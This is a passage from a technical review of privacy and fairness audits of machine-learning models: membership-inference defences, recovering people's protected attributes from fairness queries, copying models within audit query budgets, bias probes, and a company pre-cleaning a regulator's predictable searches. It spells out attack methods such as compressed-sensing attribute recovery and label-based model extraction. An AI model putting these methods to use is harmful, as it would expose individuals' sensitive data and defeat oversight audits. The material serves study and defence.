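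Private training often protects better in practice than the formula guarantees. At $\varepsilon$ between 8 and 10, it reduced the leakage of most of the 15 methods to below 1%, and the models lost between 2.5% and 10% of their performance. Sharma and colleagues found a much larger loss even at $\varepsilon = 100$, which requires less noise. Accuracy on the photographs in 100 classes fell from 48% to 14%. The loss therefore depends heavily on the training set-up, and their comparison probably makes private training look worse than it has to be. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that private training may also move the boundary, so that applicants get counterfactuals that are harder to achieve.

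Ezzeddine and colleagues also train on fewer records. They start with a tenth of the available data and repeatedly add the 50 records about which the model is least certain. For the brainwave data, this uses at most about 3,200 of 6,700 records, and the attacker can learn nothing about the rest from the model. But this procedure favours unusual and difficult records, which tend to leak the most.

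Sharma and colleagues instead train the model against the attack that hides pixels. Their method, TIER, penalises the model when hiding important pixels changes its prediction. On the 100-class photographs, the attacker's balanced accuracy fell from 79–87% to about 59%, and the model's accuracy fell from 48% to 42%. The explanations also did worse on a standard test of faithfulness, which checks whether hiding the pixels marked important lowers the model's score, the response TIER suppresses. Average results were already low, at 0.02 to 0.11, and fell to around zero.

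Members and non-members also still differed. With a tenth of the pixels hidden, predictions now changed by 0.12 for training images and 0.18 for new ones. An attacker who trains shadow models with TIER could look for this reversed signal.

### Clipping, masking and noise

A lender can also alter the explanations without changing the model. Suppose an applicant's attributions are −70 for income, −50 for debt, +6 for savings and −2 for sex. Clipping at 40 points changes the first two to −40. Masking sets any attribution of less than 5 points in either direction to zero, which removes the one for sex. Noise then shifts each number at random.

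Ben Hmida and colleagues tested these changes on saliency maps of the traffic signs. They judged quality by sensitivity, which is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and treated lower sensitivity as better.

| Defence | Members found before | Members found after | Change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 5.5% | 1.7% | −10% |
| Masking | 5.5% | 0% | +114% |
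| Noise | 5.5% | 0.1% | −88% |
| All three, in that order | 5.5% | 0% | −89% |
| Private training | 5.8% | 0.4% | −46% |

Clipping gave the least protection, and masking made the explanations unstable. Noise alone did nearly as well as all three changes together on both measures, but sensitivity is a poor measure of what an applicant loses, because a blank explanation would have a sensitivity of zero. The team's claim that its defences reduce explanation quality by at most 3.3% on average therefore does not show that the altered explanations still give the right reasons. For methods with adjustable settings, such as LIME and SHAP, the team searched for settings that leaked less, for example by scoring fewer and larger regions of an image. It chose the settings by testing them against its own attack, so a different attack might still succeed.

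In the lending example, the applicant can no longer tell that income counted against her more than debt. As with rounded Shapley values, an auditor who received the same explanation would miss the 2-point deduction for sex.

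## Bias queries that reveal who belongs to a protected group

An audit can leak personal data even if it returns only a fairness figure. Calculating a demographic parity gap requires each person's sex or race, which lenders often withhold from the developers who build their models. US lenders cannot ask about race when they decide on credit, but they still have to prove that their decisions do not discriminate. Leaving the attribute out of training does not rule out discrimination. Women complained that the Apple Card gave them lower limits than equally qualified men, although the model had not explicitly used gender.

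Many institutions therefore let only a compliance team hold the full audit set, including the protected attributes. The developers see the rest of the data, send the team their candidate models and receive a fairness figure for each. Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2022) showed in *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* that the developers can work out the hidden attributes from these figures. The same risk arises when an outside auditor holds the attributes and reports fairness figures to the company.

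### Finding one person's group

Suppose the audit set has twenty people, ten in group A and ten in group B. The developers' first model approves six people from A and four from B, so the gap in approval rates is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Their second model makes the same decisions but approves one more person. That person is in group A if the gap rises to 0.3 and in group B if it falls to 0.1.

The developers can build the second model by adding an exception for one combination of features. The two models are almost equally accurate, so neither looks suspicious. A single query is enough if the developers are willing to submit an absurd model that approves only the person they are interested in. The gap is then +0.1 or −0.1, and they can infer the person's group from its sign and that the group has ten members from its size.

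If a team reports only the size of the gap, without its sign, the developers can still sort everyone into two groups, though they don't yet know which is which. They can work that out if they know one person's sex, or if they know that one group is much smaller. Reporting equal opportunity instead of the parity gap protects only people who would not repay, because the measure leaves them out.

Even a verdict of "fair" or "not fair" can reveal who belongs to a protected group. *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier attack on a third party that gave only such verdicts during training. The attacker collected verdicts on many models and searched for group memberships consistent with every verdict. Encrypting the attributes during the calculation does not prevent these attacks, because the attacker uses the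 results of the calculation.

### Finding everyone's group with fewer queries

Testing people one at a time takes about as many queries as there are people. Hamman and colleagues needed far fewer when one group was small. Suppose the larger group has $N_1$ members and the smaller has $N_0$, and the gap is the difference between their average scores. It can be rewritten as

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{everyone's total score}}{N_1} - \left(\frac{1}{N_1}+\frac{1}{N_0}\right) \times \text{smaller group's total score}$$

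The developers know every score their model gives, and they learned the group sizes from one earlier query. They can therefore work out the smaller group's total score from each answer. For example, if 100 people have a total score of 50, and the ten in the smaller group score 0.05 lower on average than the rest, those ten people's scores add up to 4.55.

The developers next change each person's score by a small random amount and query again to get another total. After enough queries, only one small group of people fits all the totals. Compressed sensing finds that group with a number of queries that grows in proportion to $N_0 \log(n/N_0)$, where $N_0$ is the size of the group and $n$ is the size of the audit set.

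Hamman and colleagues tested this on census records, with a model that predicted income and an audit set in which about a tenth of the people were Black and the rest were white. They shifted each score by up to 0.1. The 40 models they made this way for the smaller test had an average accuracy of 86%, close to that of the original. The table shows the average of the shares of Black and white people that the attack identified correctly. Guessing would average 50%.

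| People in the audit set | Queries | Attributes recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 63% |
| 100 | 40 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 100% |

A limit on queries would have to be much stricter than these figures suggest. Suppose the developers submit a model, then a second version that raises four people's scores by 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08. If the smaller group's total score rises by 0.05, the first and third people must be its only members among the four, because no other combination gives that sum. Two exact answers therefore reveal all four people's groups, and smaller increments would allow the same two queries to cover more people.

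The compliance team could refuse to compare models that differ in only one decision, but that would not stop an attack that changes every score slightly. It could also use an audit set whose members the developers don't know, though Hamman and colleagues warn that such a set may not represent the people the model was trained on.

### Why worst-case noise spoils the figures

The team can instead add random noise to each answer. Hamman and colleagues do this with differential privacy. Their guarantee is narrower than the one in the first section and covers only the protected attribute, because the developers already have the rest of each record. Two datasets count as neighbours if they differ only in one person's group.

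The noise has to hide the change in the gap when one person switches groups. In an audit set of 9,000 men and 1,000 women, that change is at most 0.11 percentage points. But the usual method sets the noise by the largest change possible in any audit set, known as the global sensitivity. The worst case is a group of two women, one approved and one refused. If the approved woman were recorded as a man, the women's approval rate would fall from 50% to zero.

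The global sensitivity is therefore just over 50 points, even for the team with 1,000 women. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the standard Laplace mechanism would give an answer that was wrong by more than 35 points half the time, which is enough to hide a true gap of 20 points.

The team can't simply base the noise on its own figure of 0.11 points, because the amount of noise would then depend on the private data and could itself reveal something. Smooth sensitivity avoids this by also considering other audit sets, but giving less weight to those that differ more from the real one. For $m$ queries, it is

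$$\Delta = \max_{0 \le k \le N_0-2} e^{-\beta k}\left(\frac{m}{N_1+k+1}+\frac{m}{N_0-k}\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{\varepsilon}{6m}$$

Here $k$ is the number of people whose group would have to change. Getting from 1,000 women to two would take 998 changes, so for one query the worst case has almost no weight. The smooth sensitivity is still 0.11 points. The team multiplies it by $6/\varepsilon$ and by a random draw from a Cauchy distribution, then adds the result to the true gap. With $\varepsilon = 1$, half of the answers are now within 0.67 points of the truth.

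With Cauchy noise, about one answer in 16 would be wrong by more than 6.7 points. Hamman and colleagues also give a version with Laplace noise, which makes such large errors rarer but allows a small probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails.

### What the noise guarantees and costs

With $\varepsilon = 1$, any set of answers is at most 2.7 times as likely if a particular person is a woman as if that person is a man. A developer who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the person was a woman could raise that estimate to at most 23%. These limits apply to all $m$ answers together, whatever models the developers submit. Developers can still guess someone's sex from other features, such as weekly working hours.

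Answering more queries under the same guarantee requires more noise. If the team with 1,000 women answers ten queries, the typical error rises from 0.67 to 6.7 points. With 100 queries, it would reach 67 points. The arrangement therefore suits a lender that tests a few finished models on a large audit set better than one that checks every version during development.

The next table gives the results that Hamman and colleagues report for 400 queries on 1,000 census records. The errors are in percentage points.

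| $\varepsilon$ | Average error, smooth sensitivity | Average error, global sensitivity | Attributes recovered, smooth | Attributes recovered, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.0 | 89.3 | 52% | 49% |
| 10 | 4.2 | 21.6 | 52% | 52% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 5.4 | 55% | 49% |
| No noise | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Both kinds of noise stopped the attack, but the reported errors are much smaller than the published formula implies. With about 104 Black people in the audit set and $\varepsilon = 100$, half of the answers under smooth sensitivity should be wrong by more than 26 points, not 0.02. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the noise should exceed any possible gap. Positive and negative errors may have cancelled out in the averages. Either way, the table is a poor guide to the accuracy of a single answer.

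The most accurate row also has almost no formal guarantee, because $e^{100}$ is a 44-digit number. Its protection depends on the attack tested and was weaker on the smaller audit set, where the attack recovered 67% of the attributes with 100 people and 40 queries.

### What a fair decision reveals about an applicant

Training a model to be fair also changes what it leaks. Studies disagree on whether it leaks more or less, largely because they examine different kinds of private information. An attacker may want to know a new applicant's sex, a past borrower's sex, or whether someone's file was in the training data.

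For a new applicant, equal approval rates help. Suppose the lender approves 70% of men and 50% of women, as in the first section, and the attacker sees only the decision. If he guesses that everyone approved is a man and everyone refused is a woman, he is right about 70% of the men and 50% of the women, an average of 60%. In *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy* (2022), Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet prove that no attacker who sees only decisions can do better:

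$$\text{highest balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}(1 + \text{gap})$$

When a model's predictions show no gap between groups, the attacker can only guess. Training models for demographic parity lowered the attack's accuracy to about 50%, but the attack had reached only 53% to 58% on the original models for census and medical-spending data, so there was little leakage to remove. The models' own accuracy fell by 15% on the census data and 5% on the medical data.

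The formula does not cover confidence scores, which can differ between men and women even when approval rates are equal. For scores, the team used adversarial debiasing, which trains a second model to predict the protected attribute from the first model's scores and penalises the first model when the predictions are correct. This also made the attack little better than random guessing.

Other definitions of fairness don't offer the same protection. Equalized odds requires that men and women who would repay be approved at the same rate, and that men and women who would not repay also be approved at the same rate as each other. Suppose 80% of men and 60% of women would repay, and the lender approves exactly those people. The lender satisfies equalized odds, but the approval rates differ by 20 points, and an attacker can still guess an applicant's sex from the decision with 60% accuracy.

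The same three researchers had found a less clear pattern in *DIKAIOS* (2022), an audit of two fair-training methods on five datasets. They varied the minority's share of the data and measured how well an attacker could infer race, sex or age from the model's scores. The attacker's success did not rise or fall consistently across datasets. Yet the models met a common industry standard, which requires the ratio between the two groups' results to be at least 80%.

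That standard still allows some leakage. A lender that approves 50% of men and 40% of women meets it, but an attacker who sees the decisions can guess an applicant's sex with 55% accuracy, and the scores may reveal more. The Dikaios audit also gave the models the protected attribute as an input, to measure the worst case. Fair training therefore protects an applicant's sex only as far as it equalizes the two groups' outputs that the attacker sees.

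### Reconstructing the sex of past borrowers

Knowing that a model is fair can help an attacker infer the protected attributes of people in its training data. Ferry and colleagues assume that the attacker has every column of the training set except the protected attribute, knows the model's decisions on those records, and has similar records that include the attribute. The attacker trains a separate model to guess each person's protected attribute, such as sex, then corrects the guesses that conflict with what is known about the target model's fairness.

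Suppose the lender approved ten of twenty past borrowers. The attacker guesses each borrower's gender, and under those guesses eight of ten men and two of ten women were approved, which are rates of 80% and 20%. But the lender has announced that each group's approval rate is within 10 points of the overall rate of 50%, so at least some of the guesses must be wrong.

The attacker looks for the smallest correction that fits the announcement. He relabels two approved men as women and two refused women as men, choosing the people he was least sure about. The rates are now 60% and 40%. Some of the new labels may be wrong, but the labels improve overall if his uncertain guesses were wrong often enough.

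Checking every possible set of labels is impractical for a large dataset, so Ferry and colleagues calculate how many people to relabel in each of four categories: approved men, refused men, approved women and refused women. Within each category, the attacker changes the least certain guesses first. This finds the same best correction as checking every set, with far less searching.

The tests covered three census datasets (the largest with about 136,000 records), two fair-training methods and four definitions of fairness. The corrections improved the reconstruction even when the attacker's initial guesses already drew on the model's decisions. Keeping the fairness figure secret gave limited protection, because an attacker could estimate it and still do well.

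This is consistent with the result for new applicants. A parity constraint can make one decision useless for guessing one person's sex, yet still let an attacker estimate how many men and women are among everyone approved. The attack needs most of the training set, so it is a greater danger from someone with breached data than from an ordinary customer.

### Who pays for fairness in membership risk

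Fair training can also make it easier to tell whose records the lender used for training. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested this with membership inference attacks that used a separate threshold for each combination of group and true outcome. They used knowledge of the training set to choose the best thresholds, so their results estimate the risk from a very strong attacker.

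The researchers trained decision trees on law-school records to have equal error rates for white and non-white students. Before fair training, the model was least accurate for white students with the unfavourable outcome, who made up 2.7% of the data. Fair training raised the attack's balanced accuracy from 71.1% to 81.8% for these students, but only from 72.6% to 74.5% for non-white students with the same outcome. The study uses "unprivileged" to mean the subgroup on which the model performs worst, which is not always part of a minority.

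The model's accuracy explains the increase. For the white students with the unfavourable outcome, accuracy rose from 43.4% to 54.3% on training records, but only from 10.8% to 11.8% on new records. The model had met the fairness constraint largely by memorising individuals. With shallower trees, which could memorise less, the risk for these students rose only from 56.1% to 58.3%.

A lender can also adjust a model's decisions after training to make its errors more equal. In Chang and Shokri's test on artificial data, this lowered the membership risk for the worst-served subgroup from 63.9% to 55%, but did not serve that subgroup much better. The adjustment mainly made the model worse for another subgroup, whose accuracy on training records fell from 85.6% to 48.4%.

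More recent results show that a fairness method's effect on privacy also depends on the type of model. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) compared five fairness methods on six real datasets and one artificial one. The method that Chang and Shokri used did poorly on decision trees and neural networks, but for random forests it generally reduced membership risk more than the other methods that adjust the data or the training. A lender therefore has to test the model it plans to use.

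The smallest subgroups remained the most exposed, with or without fair training. Suleymanov and colleagues attribute this to each record in a small group contributing a larger share of what the model learns about that group. If the groups are distinct enough for the model to learn about them separately, removing one person from a group of 50 changes what it learns about the group roughly ten times as much as removing one from a group of 500.

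### Combining fair training with private training

Differentially private training made the attacks little better than guessing in most of these tests, but it reduced model accuracy far more for some groups than for others. On bank-marketing records, a private random forest's accuracy for customers under 25 fell by 55 percentage points, to less than 5%, among those with the favourable outcome and rose by 14 points among those with the unfavourable one. The model evidently predicted the unfavourable outcome for nearly everyone.

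Such a model can look fair. For example, a lender that refuses every applicant has no parity gap between groups. Suleymanov and colleagues found that fairness measures often improved under private training for this reason.

Ferry and colleagues' 2023 survey also explains a theoretical conflict between differential privacy and guaranteed fairness. Under pure differential privacy, where $\delta$ is zero, if a training procedure can produce a model from one dataset, it must have some chance of producing the same model from any other. But any model that approves some people and refuses others is unfair on some dataset, such as one where everyone approved is a man and everyone refused is a woman. A private procedure that guarantees a fair result on every dataset can therefore produce only models that give everyone the same decision.

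A lender can avoid this by accepting a procedure that is approximately fair with high probability. An auditor should measure both the gap and the resulting model's accuracy for each combination of group and outcome. In the 2026 tests, fairness methods changed overall accuracy by only 1 to 3 points but changed accuracy for individual subgroups by as much as 33 points.

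## Bias probes, 2026: measuring unfairness without copying the model

A lender might try to stop people from copying its model by setting a query limit that still allows enough queries for an audit. Whether such a limit exists depends on how many queries an honest audit needs.

### The query budget of an audit

The simplest audit submits randomly chosen men and women and compares their approval rates. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an unlucky sample misleads the auditor. If $\tau$ is a group's true approval rate and $\hat{\tau}$ is the rate among $n$ randomly chosen members, then

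$$P(|\hat{\tau}-\tau| \ge \Delta) \le 2e^{-2\Delta^2 n}$$

To measure the parity gap to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the auditor can measure each group's rate to within 2.5 points and accept a 2.5% chance of failure for each group. Setting both $\Delta$ and the right-hand side to 0.025 gives $n = \ln(80)/0.00125$, which is 3,506 people per group or 7,012 queries in total. Measuring the gap to within 1 point would take 25 times as many queries.

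These figures are conservative, since applying the inequality to the difference between the two rates, instead of to each rate separately, lowers the requirement for 5 points to 1,476 people per group. Even this smaller audit takes 2,952 queries, 58 times as many as an attacker needs to copy a logistic regression with 50 features, which can be done by solving equations from 51 exact scores. Any query limit that allows the audit therefore also allows the model to be copied.

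The table compares the cautious audit's 7,012 queries with the number needed to copy the models in the earlier cases. The comparison changes when the model is more complex or the service returns only labels.

| Model and output | Queries to copy | Compared with the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 50 features, exact scores | 51 | 137 times fewer |
| The same model, labels only | About 500 | 14 times fewer |
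| Small neural network, scores | 5,410 | Slightly fewer |
| Small neural network, labels only | 108,200 | 15 times more |
| Decision tree for census incomes, labels only | 244,188 | 35 times more |

A limit of 10,000 queries would therefore allow the audit but stop the copiers in the last two rows, as long as the copiers could not spread their queries over several accounts.

The precision an auditor needs depends on the legal standard. Cen and Alur propose treating audits as hypothesis tests, in which the law's presumption is the null hypothesis and whoever disputes it bears the burden of proof. Suppose the law presumes that the lender complies and allows a gap of 5 points. An auditor who measures 8 points, give or take 5, has not disproved compliance, because the true gap could be as small as 3. Narrowing the margin to just under 3 points would take almost 10,000 people per group by the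 cautious method.

### Large models and inputs the auditor does not choose

The number of queries needed to copy a model grows with the model's complexity, but the number needed to audit it by random sampling does not. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) found that auditing a language model can take fewer queries than imitating it reliably. They audited a hate-speech detector and GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that they used to infer people's occupations from short biographies.

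The audit compared groups by AUC instead of approval rate. For the detector, AUC is the probability that it scores a random hateful comment higher than a random harmless one. The method trains two small language models to match all the scores received so far, while making the AUC gap between groups as large as possible in one model and as small as possible in the other. The auditor then queries the detector on the texts where the two models disagree most, and stops when their gaps are close.

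This method needed 144 queries for the detector and 340 for GPT-4.1-mini to bring the average error below 0.02. Random sampling from each group needed 5,956 and 1,748, respectively. The small models imitated the audited ones reliably only after roughly 500 to 750 queries, so a limit of 400 would have allowed either audit with this method but not a reliable imitation, even on this one task.

These counts come from averages over 20 runs, so a single audit could be further off. The method also needs the correct answer for every text. For GPT-4.1-mini, Hartmann and colleagues also report that their method needed 148 queries to meet a looser target, an error below 0.05. But the true gaps were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor who sent no queries and reported a gap of zero would also have met that target.

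Being able to choose the inputs helps someone copy a model most when the service returns only labels. They can then halve the error in their estimate of each point on the decision boundary with one more query. If a neutral party draws the applicants at random instead, halving the copy's error takes about twice as many labels. Copying a 50-feature rule closely enough to misclassify only about 1% of applicants then takes on the order of 5,000 labels, about as many as the audit uses. Random selection doesn't give this protection if the service returns exact scores, because the scores of almost any 51 different applicants give enough equations to solve for the rule.

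### Learning the model first

An auditor can also copy the model deliberately and measure the copy. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) compares this approach with random sampling. The paper assumes that the auditor knows what type of model the lender uses and how applicants' features are distributed, so measuring the copy takes no further queries.

An imperfect copy can still give a good estimate of the original model's parity gap. If the two models disagree on a share $\alpha$ of applicants, and the smaller group makes up a share $p$ of all applicants, their parity gaps differ by at most $\alpha/p$. When half the applicants are women, a copy that disagrees with the original on 2.5% of applicants gives the gap to within 5 percentage points. When only a tenth are women, the same guarantee requires a copy that disagrees on no more than 0.5%.

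For linear rules and bell-shaped populations, Yan and Zhang give a method that uses only labels. The auditor rescales each group's features so that they are uncorrelated, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Suppose the lender refuses the average man, but would approve him if his income alone were 1.5 standard deviations higher or his savings alone were 2 higher. The distance $r$ from the average man to the boundary satisfies

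$$\frac{1}{r^2} = \frac{1}{1.5^2} + \frac{1}{2^2}$$

so $r$ is 1.2. In a bell curve, 11.5% of people lie more than 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the lender approves 11.5% of men. If the average woman would need 2 standard deviations more income or 2.67 more savings, her distance is 1.6 and the lender approves 5.5% of women. The gap is 6 points.

If finding each crossing point takes about ten queries, as it does when copying a model from its labels, two groups with 50 features would take about 1,000 queries. Extra precision takes few additional queries, but this auditor ends up with a copy of the lender's model.

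Yan and Zhang prove that, for linear rules in such populations, whichever of the two approaches needs fewer queries is close to the best possible. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of queries grows with the smaller of $d$, the number of features, and $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. They also show that, for any sufficiently flexible type of model, there are cases where no method of choosing queries does much better than random sampling.

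Learning has another advantage if the lender changes its model after the audit. Suppose an auditor tests 500 of 1,000 women, and the lender's type of model is flexible enough to decide each woman's case separately. The lender could later switch to a model that gives the tested women the same answers but treats the others differently, moving the women's overall approval rate by up to 50 percentage points.

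Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if every model of the same type that fits the recorded answers has a gap within $\varepsilon$ of the estimate. In tests with 20 to 120 queries on criminal-risk and student records, their algorithm left the narrowest range of possible gaps at every query budget, but it was not consistently the most accurate at estimating the current gap. The guarantee assumes that the model's owner answers truthfully during the audit, and an owner who recognises the auditor may not.

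### What explanations save an auditor

Explanations can shorten an audit for the same reason that they make copying easier. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) studied how many queries explanations save when an auditor wants to know whether a model is sensitive to a particular feature, meaning that changing that feature alone can change a decision. Sensitivity is different from the parity gap, because a model that ignores sex can still approve women at a lower rate than men.

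An auditor who receives no explanations submits random pairs of applications that differ only in that feature. If the decision changes in 1% of pairs, testing about 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one change.

For a linear model, a single counterfactual can replace all of these. If the service uses straight-line distance and lets every feature vary, the counterfactual reveals the weights, as in the refused loan example, so the auditor only has to check whether the feature in question changed.

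An anchor is an explanation that gives a range of inputs over which the decision stays the same, such as all applicants with an income above £40,000 and debts below £10,000. The auditor can treat invented applicants in that range as extra labelled examples without querying the service. In the worst case, the range adds nothing to the original label, so the auditor needs about as many queries as without anchors. On census records, though, typical anchors let the auditor learn a linear model more accurately with fewer than half as many queries.

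For a decision tree, the service can show the path of tests that led to a decision. If the feature being audited is not on the path, the auditor changes another value to reach a different branch. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of nodes in the tree, but the averages were far lower for the deepest trees that Yadav and colleagues tested.

| Data and feature | Nodes in the tree | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
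|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes, sex | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit defaults, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

Every tree in the experiment used the feature, so these averages reflect only the effort of finding a dependence that exists. The auditor would have to explore the whole tree to rule one out. The method also counts a feature as sensitive as soon as it appears on a path, although a tree can test a feature and reach the same decision either way. The auditor should therefore confirm the result with a paired test.

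The savings disappear if the auditor has to check the explanations. By Hoeffding's inequality, it takes about 18,400 queries to confirm, to within 1 percentage point, that the model makes the same decision throughout an anchor's range. The test without explanations takes 300 pairs.

### Comparing one man with one woman

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes learning only how the model's decisions differ between groups. The auditor submits data on one person from each group. With two groups, such as men and women, the service returns +1 if the model would approve only the man, −1 if it would approve only the woman, and 0 if it would approve both or neither. A bias probe is a function that predicts this result for every pair.

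The average answer equals the parity gap. If the lender approves 70% of men and 50% of women, a random pair gives +1 with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and −1 with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The average is 0.20, which matches the 20-point gap in approval rates. Other ways of pairing men with women give the same average, as long as the men and women paired still represent their groups.

The auditor begins with every probe that the lender's type of model could produce and draws random pairs. For example, the lender might use an income threshold of £30,000 for everyone, £40,000 for everyone, or £30,000 for men and £40,000 for women.

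| Man's income | Woman's income | What the three rules predict, in that order | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50,000 | £45,000 | 0, 0, 0 | The auditor skips the pair |
| £35,000 | £35,000 | 0, 0, +1 | The answer is 0, which rules out unequal thresholds |
| £35,000 | £25,000 | +1, 0 (two rules left) | The answer is +1, so the threshold is £30,000 |

The auditor queries only pairs on which the remaining probes disagree. After enough draws, any probe that fits all the answers is probably wrong about only a small share of pairs. A probe that is wrong about 1% of pairs estimates the gap to within 2 points.

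A probe can also show where unequal treatment occurs. For example, the auditor can average the probe's predictions over pairs of people who both earn about £35,000 and compare the result with averages at other incomes. On criminal-risk records, Ajarra and Basu found larger disparities for non-white people who had been arrested several times.

The number of queries depends on how many pairs the auditor has to check individually. However many applicants lie on a circle in a chart of income and savings, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. An auditor who wants to be sure that a linear rule approves all of them therefore has to ask about each one. Ajarra and Basu define a similar measure for probes, the multi-star number, which is the largest number of pairs such that, for some starting probe, each pair could be the only one on which another possible probe differs from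 it.

The paper gives an example in which this number is infinite for learning a linear model but only 3 for learning the probe. The example, however, allows each man to be paired only with a woman whose two features are his own rotated by a quarter turn, a restriction no real audit would require. The paper also shows that the advantage disappears if the auditor may choose any pair. For a linear rule centred on zero, two people with opposite features get opposite decisions, so comparing them reveals both.

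### How much a pair's answer hides

An answer of +1 or −1 reveals the decisions for both people, and only 0 leaves doubt. In the example with approval rates of 70% and 50%, the answer reveals both decisions for half of all random pairs. On average, it carries 1.44 of the 1.88 bits in the two decisions, so it hides less than a quarter of the information.

A copier who can choose the pairs can uncover the lender's individual decisions. One answer of +1 identifies a man whom the lender approves. Submitting him again with any woman reveals her decision, because 0 now means that the lender approves her and +1 means that it refuses her. Each later query then reveals as much as an ordinary label, and copying a 50-feature linear rule again takes about 500 queries. In Ajarra and Basu's procedure, the auditor fixes the pairing method in advance and can choose only which of the random pairs to ask about.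 The lender would have to enforce this restriction to keep the protection against copying.

Ajarra and Basu also state that recovering a model from bias probes is NP-hard, which would mean that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Their proof concerns the narrower problem of deciding whether at most $B$ pairs, chosen from a permitted list, can tell apart all the models on a given list. This is equivalent to deciding whether at most $B$ medical tests can distinguish every disease on a list, a problem known to be NP-complete.

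A copier doesn't need the smallest set. If the list has 1,000 models and the copier asks only about pairs on which the remaining models disagree, each answer eliminates at least one model, so 999 answers are always enough, and usually far fewer are needed. NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and the lender's model may be an easy one. A copier may also be satisfied with a model that is right for 99% of applicants.

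The proof does not depend on hiding individual decisions. In each pair it constructs, every candidate model approves the first person, so the answer always reveals the second person's decision. By the same argument, choosing the fewest ordinary label queries is also NP-complete, yet attackers have copied models from labels since 2005, so the result gives the lender no practical assurance.

### Testing the probes against both alternatives

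Ajarra and Basu compared their method with direct estimation and with learning the model first. They audited linear models, random forests and neural networks on criminal-risk, German credit and student records. After 1,000 queries, their method generally gave much smaller errors than either alternative, although learning the model could bring the error to almost zero when it identified the right one. This was possible because the auditor had a finite list of candidates that included the true model, which a real auditor would rarely have.

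They also compared the probes with Yan and Zhang's algorithm on linear models. On the criminal-risk records, the errors were 0.002 and 0.005 percentage points, a difference too small to matter in an audit.

Ajarra and Basu measure leakage by how far the answers narrow the list of possible models. Going from 1,000 candidates to 20 leaks $\log_2(1000/20)$, or about 5.6 bits, out of a possible 10. The probes leaked substantially less than learning the model did. But if the remaining 20 models make nearly the same decisions, the copier can use any of them, so copying can succeed even when measured leakage is low.

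An auditor who needs only the size of the gap can average the answers from 1,476 random pairs without learning a probe. At approval rates of 70% and 50%, those answers would reveal both decisions in about 738 pairs, enough to train a rough copy of a 50-feature linear rule. The lender could release only the average, which would give a copier almost no information about the rule, but then the auditor would have to trust the lender to calculate it correctly.

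## Meta's ad library and the problem of a recognised audit

A flood of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram upset Japanese regulators in 2024. The regulators could search for such ads by keyword in the Ad Library, a public database of ads on both platforms. On 31 December 2025, Reuters published an investigation, based on internal Meta documents, into how Meta, which owns the platforms, had handled these searches. Carrier Management reprinted the story.

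According to the documents, Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify the identity of every advertiser. Meta estimated that verifying all its advertisers would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. Its staff had realised that the regulators used the library as a "simple test" of how well Meta dealt with scams. The staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library searched for most, repeated those searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. One memo reported fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none in the last four days. The stated aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

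A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the rule that Meta feared. Meta then added the method to a "playbook" for other markets, including the United States, Europe and India.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that removing scam ads from the library was not misleading, because it also removed them from the platforms. He said that users' reports of scams had fallen by half in a year, and denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

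Regulators are still pursuing the wider problem. In a press release of 3 December 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, the European Commission said that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of scam ads. Meta can still contest this preliminary finding.

### Why researchers on fairness audits cite the case

The regulators were using a search tool, the Ad Library, rather than auditing a model for fairness. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites the case because fairness audits have the same weakness. A company that can predict the test can improve its result without improving the rest of its service as much. The paper describes the search terms as the regulators' own, whereas Reuters describes them as terms used by Ad Library users in Japan, which Meta used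 to anticipate the regulators' searches.

The search results were accurate, since the deleted ads had gone, but they had become a poor guide to the ads that other searches would have found. In a fairness audit, a company could also give false answers, for example by approving a woman in the audit when it would refuse her as a customer.

A company can often tell which queries come from an auditor. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, note that regulators currently have to notify companies before an audit. If the company also sets up a special interface for the auditor, every query sent through it is part of the audit.

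### What an auditor can learn from one interface

Suppose the imaginary lender approves 70% of men and 50% of women, but its audit interface approves both at the same rate. The auditor would get the same answers from a fair lender's interface. With ten thousand more queries, the auditor could measure the interface more precisely but would still learn nothing about the brokers' customers.

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an unfair company can pass any audit that a fair one could pass, provided it knows the audit queries and the fairness measure. It can simply give the answers a fair company would give. An audit that no set of answers could pass would fail every company, however fair. An auditor with no other evidence can therefore certify only the interface, which may behave differently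 from the deployed system.

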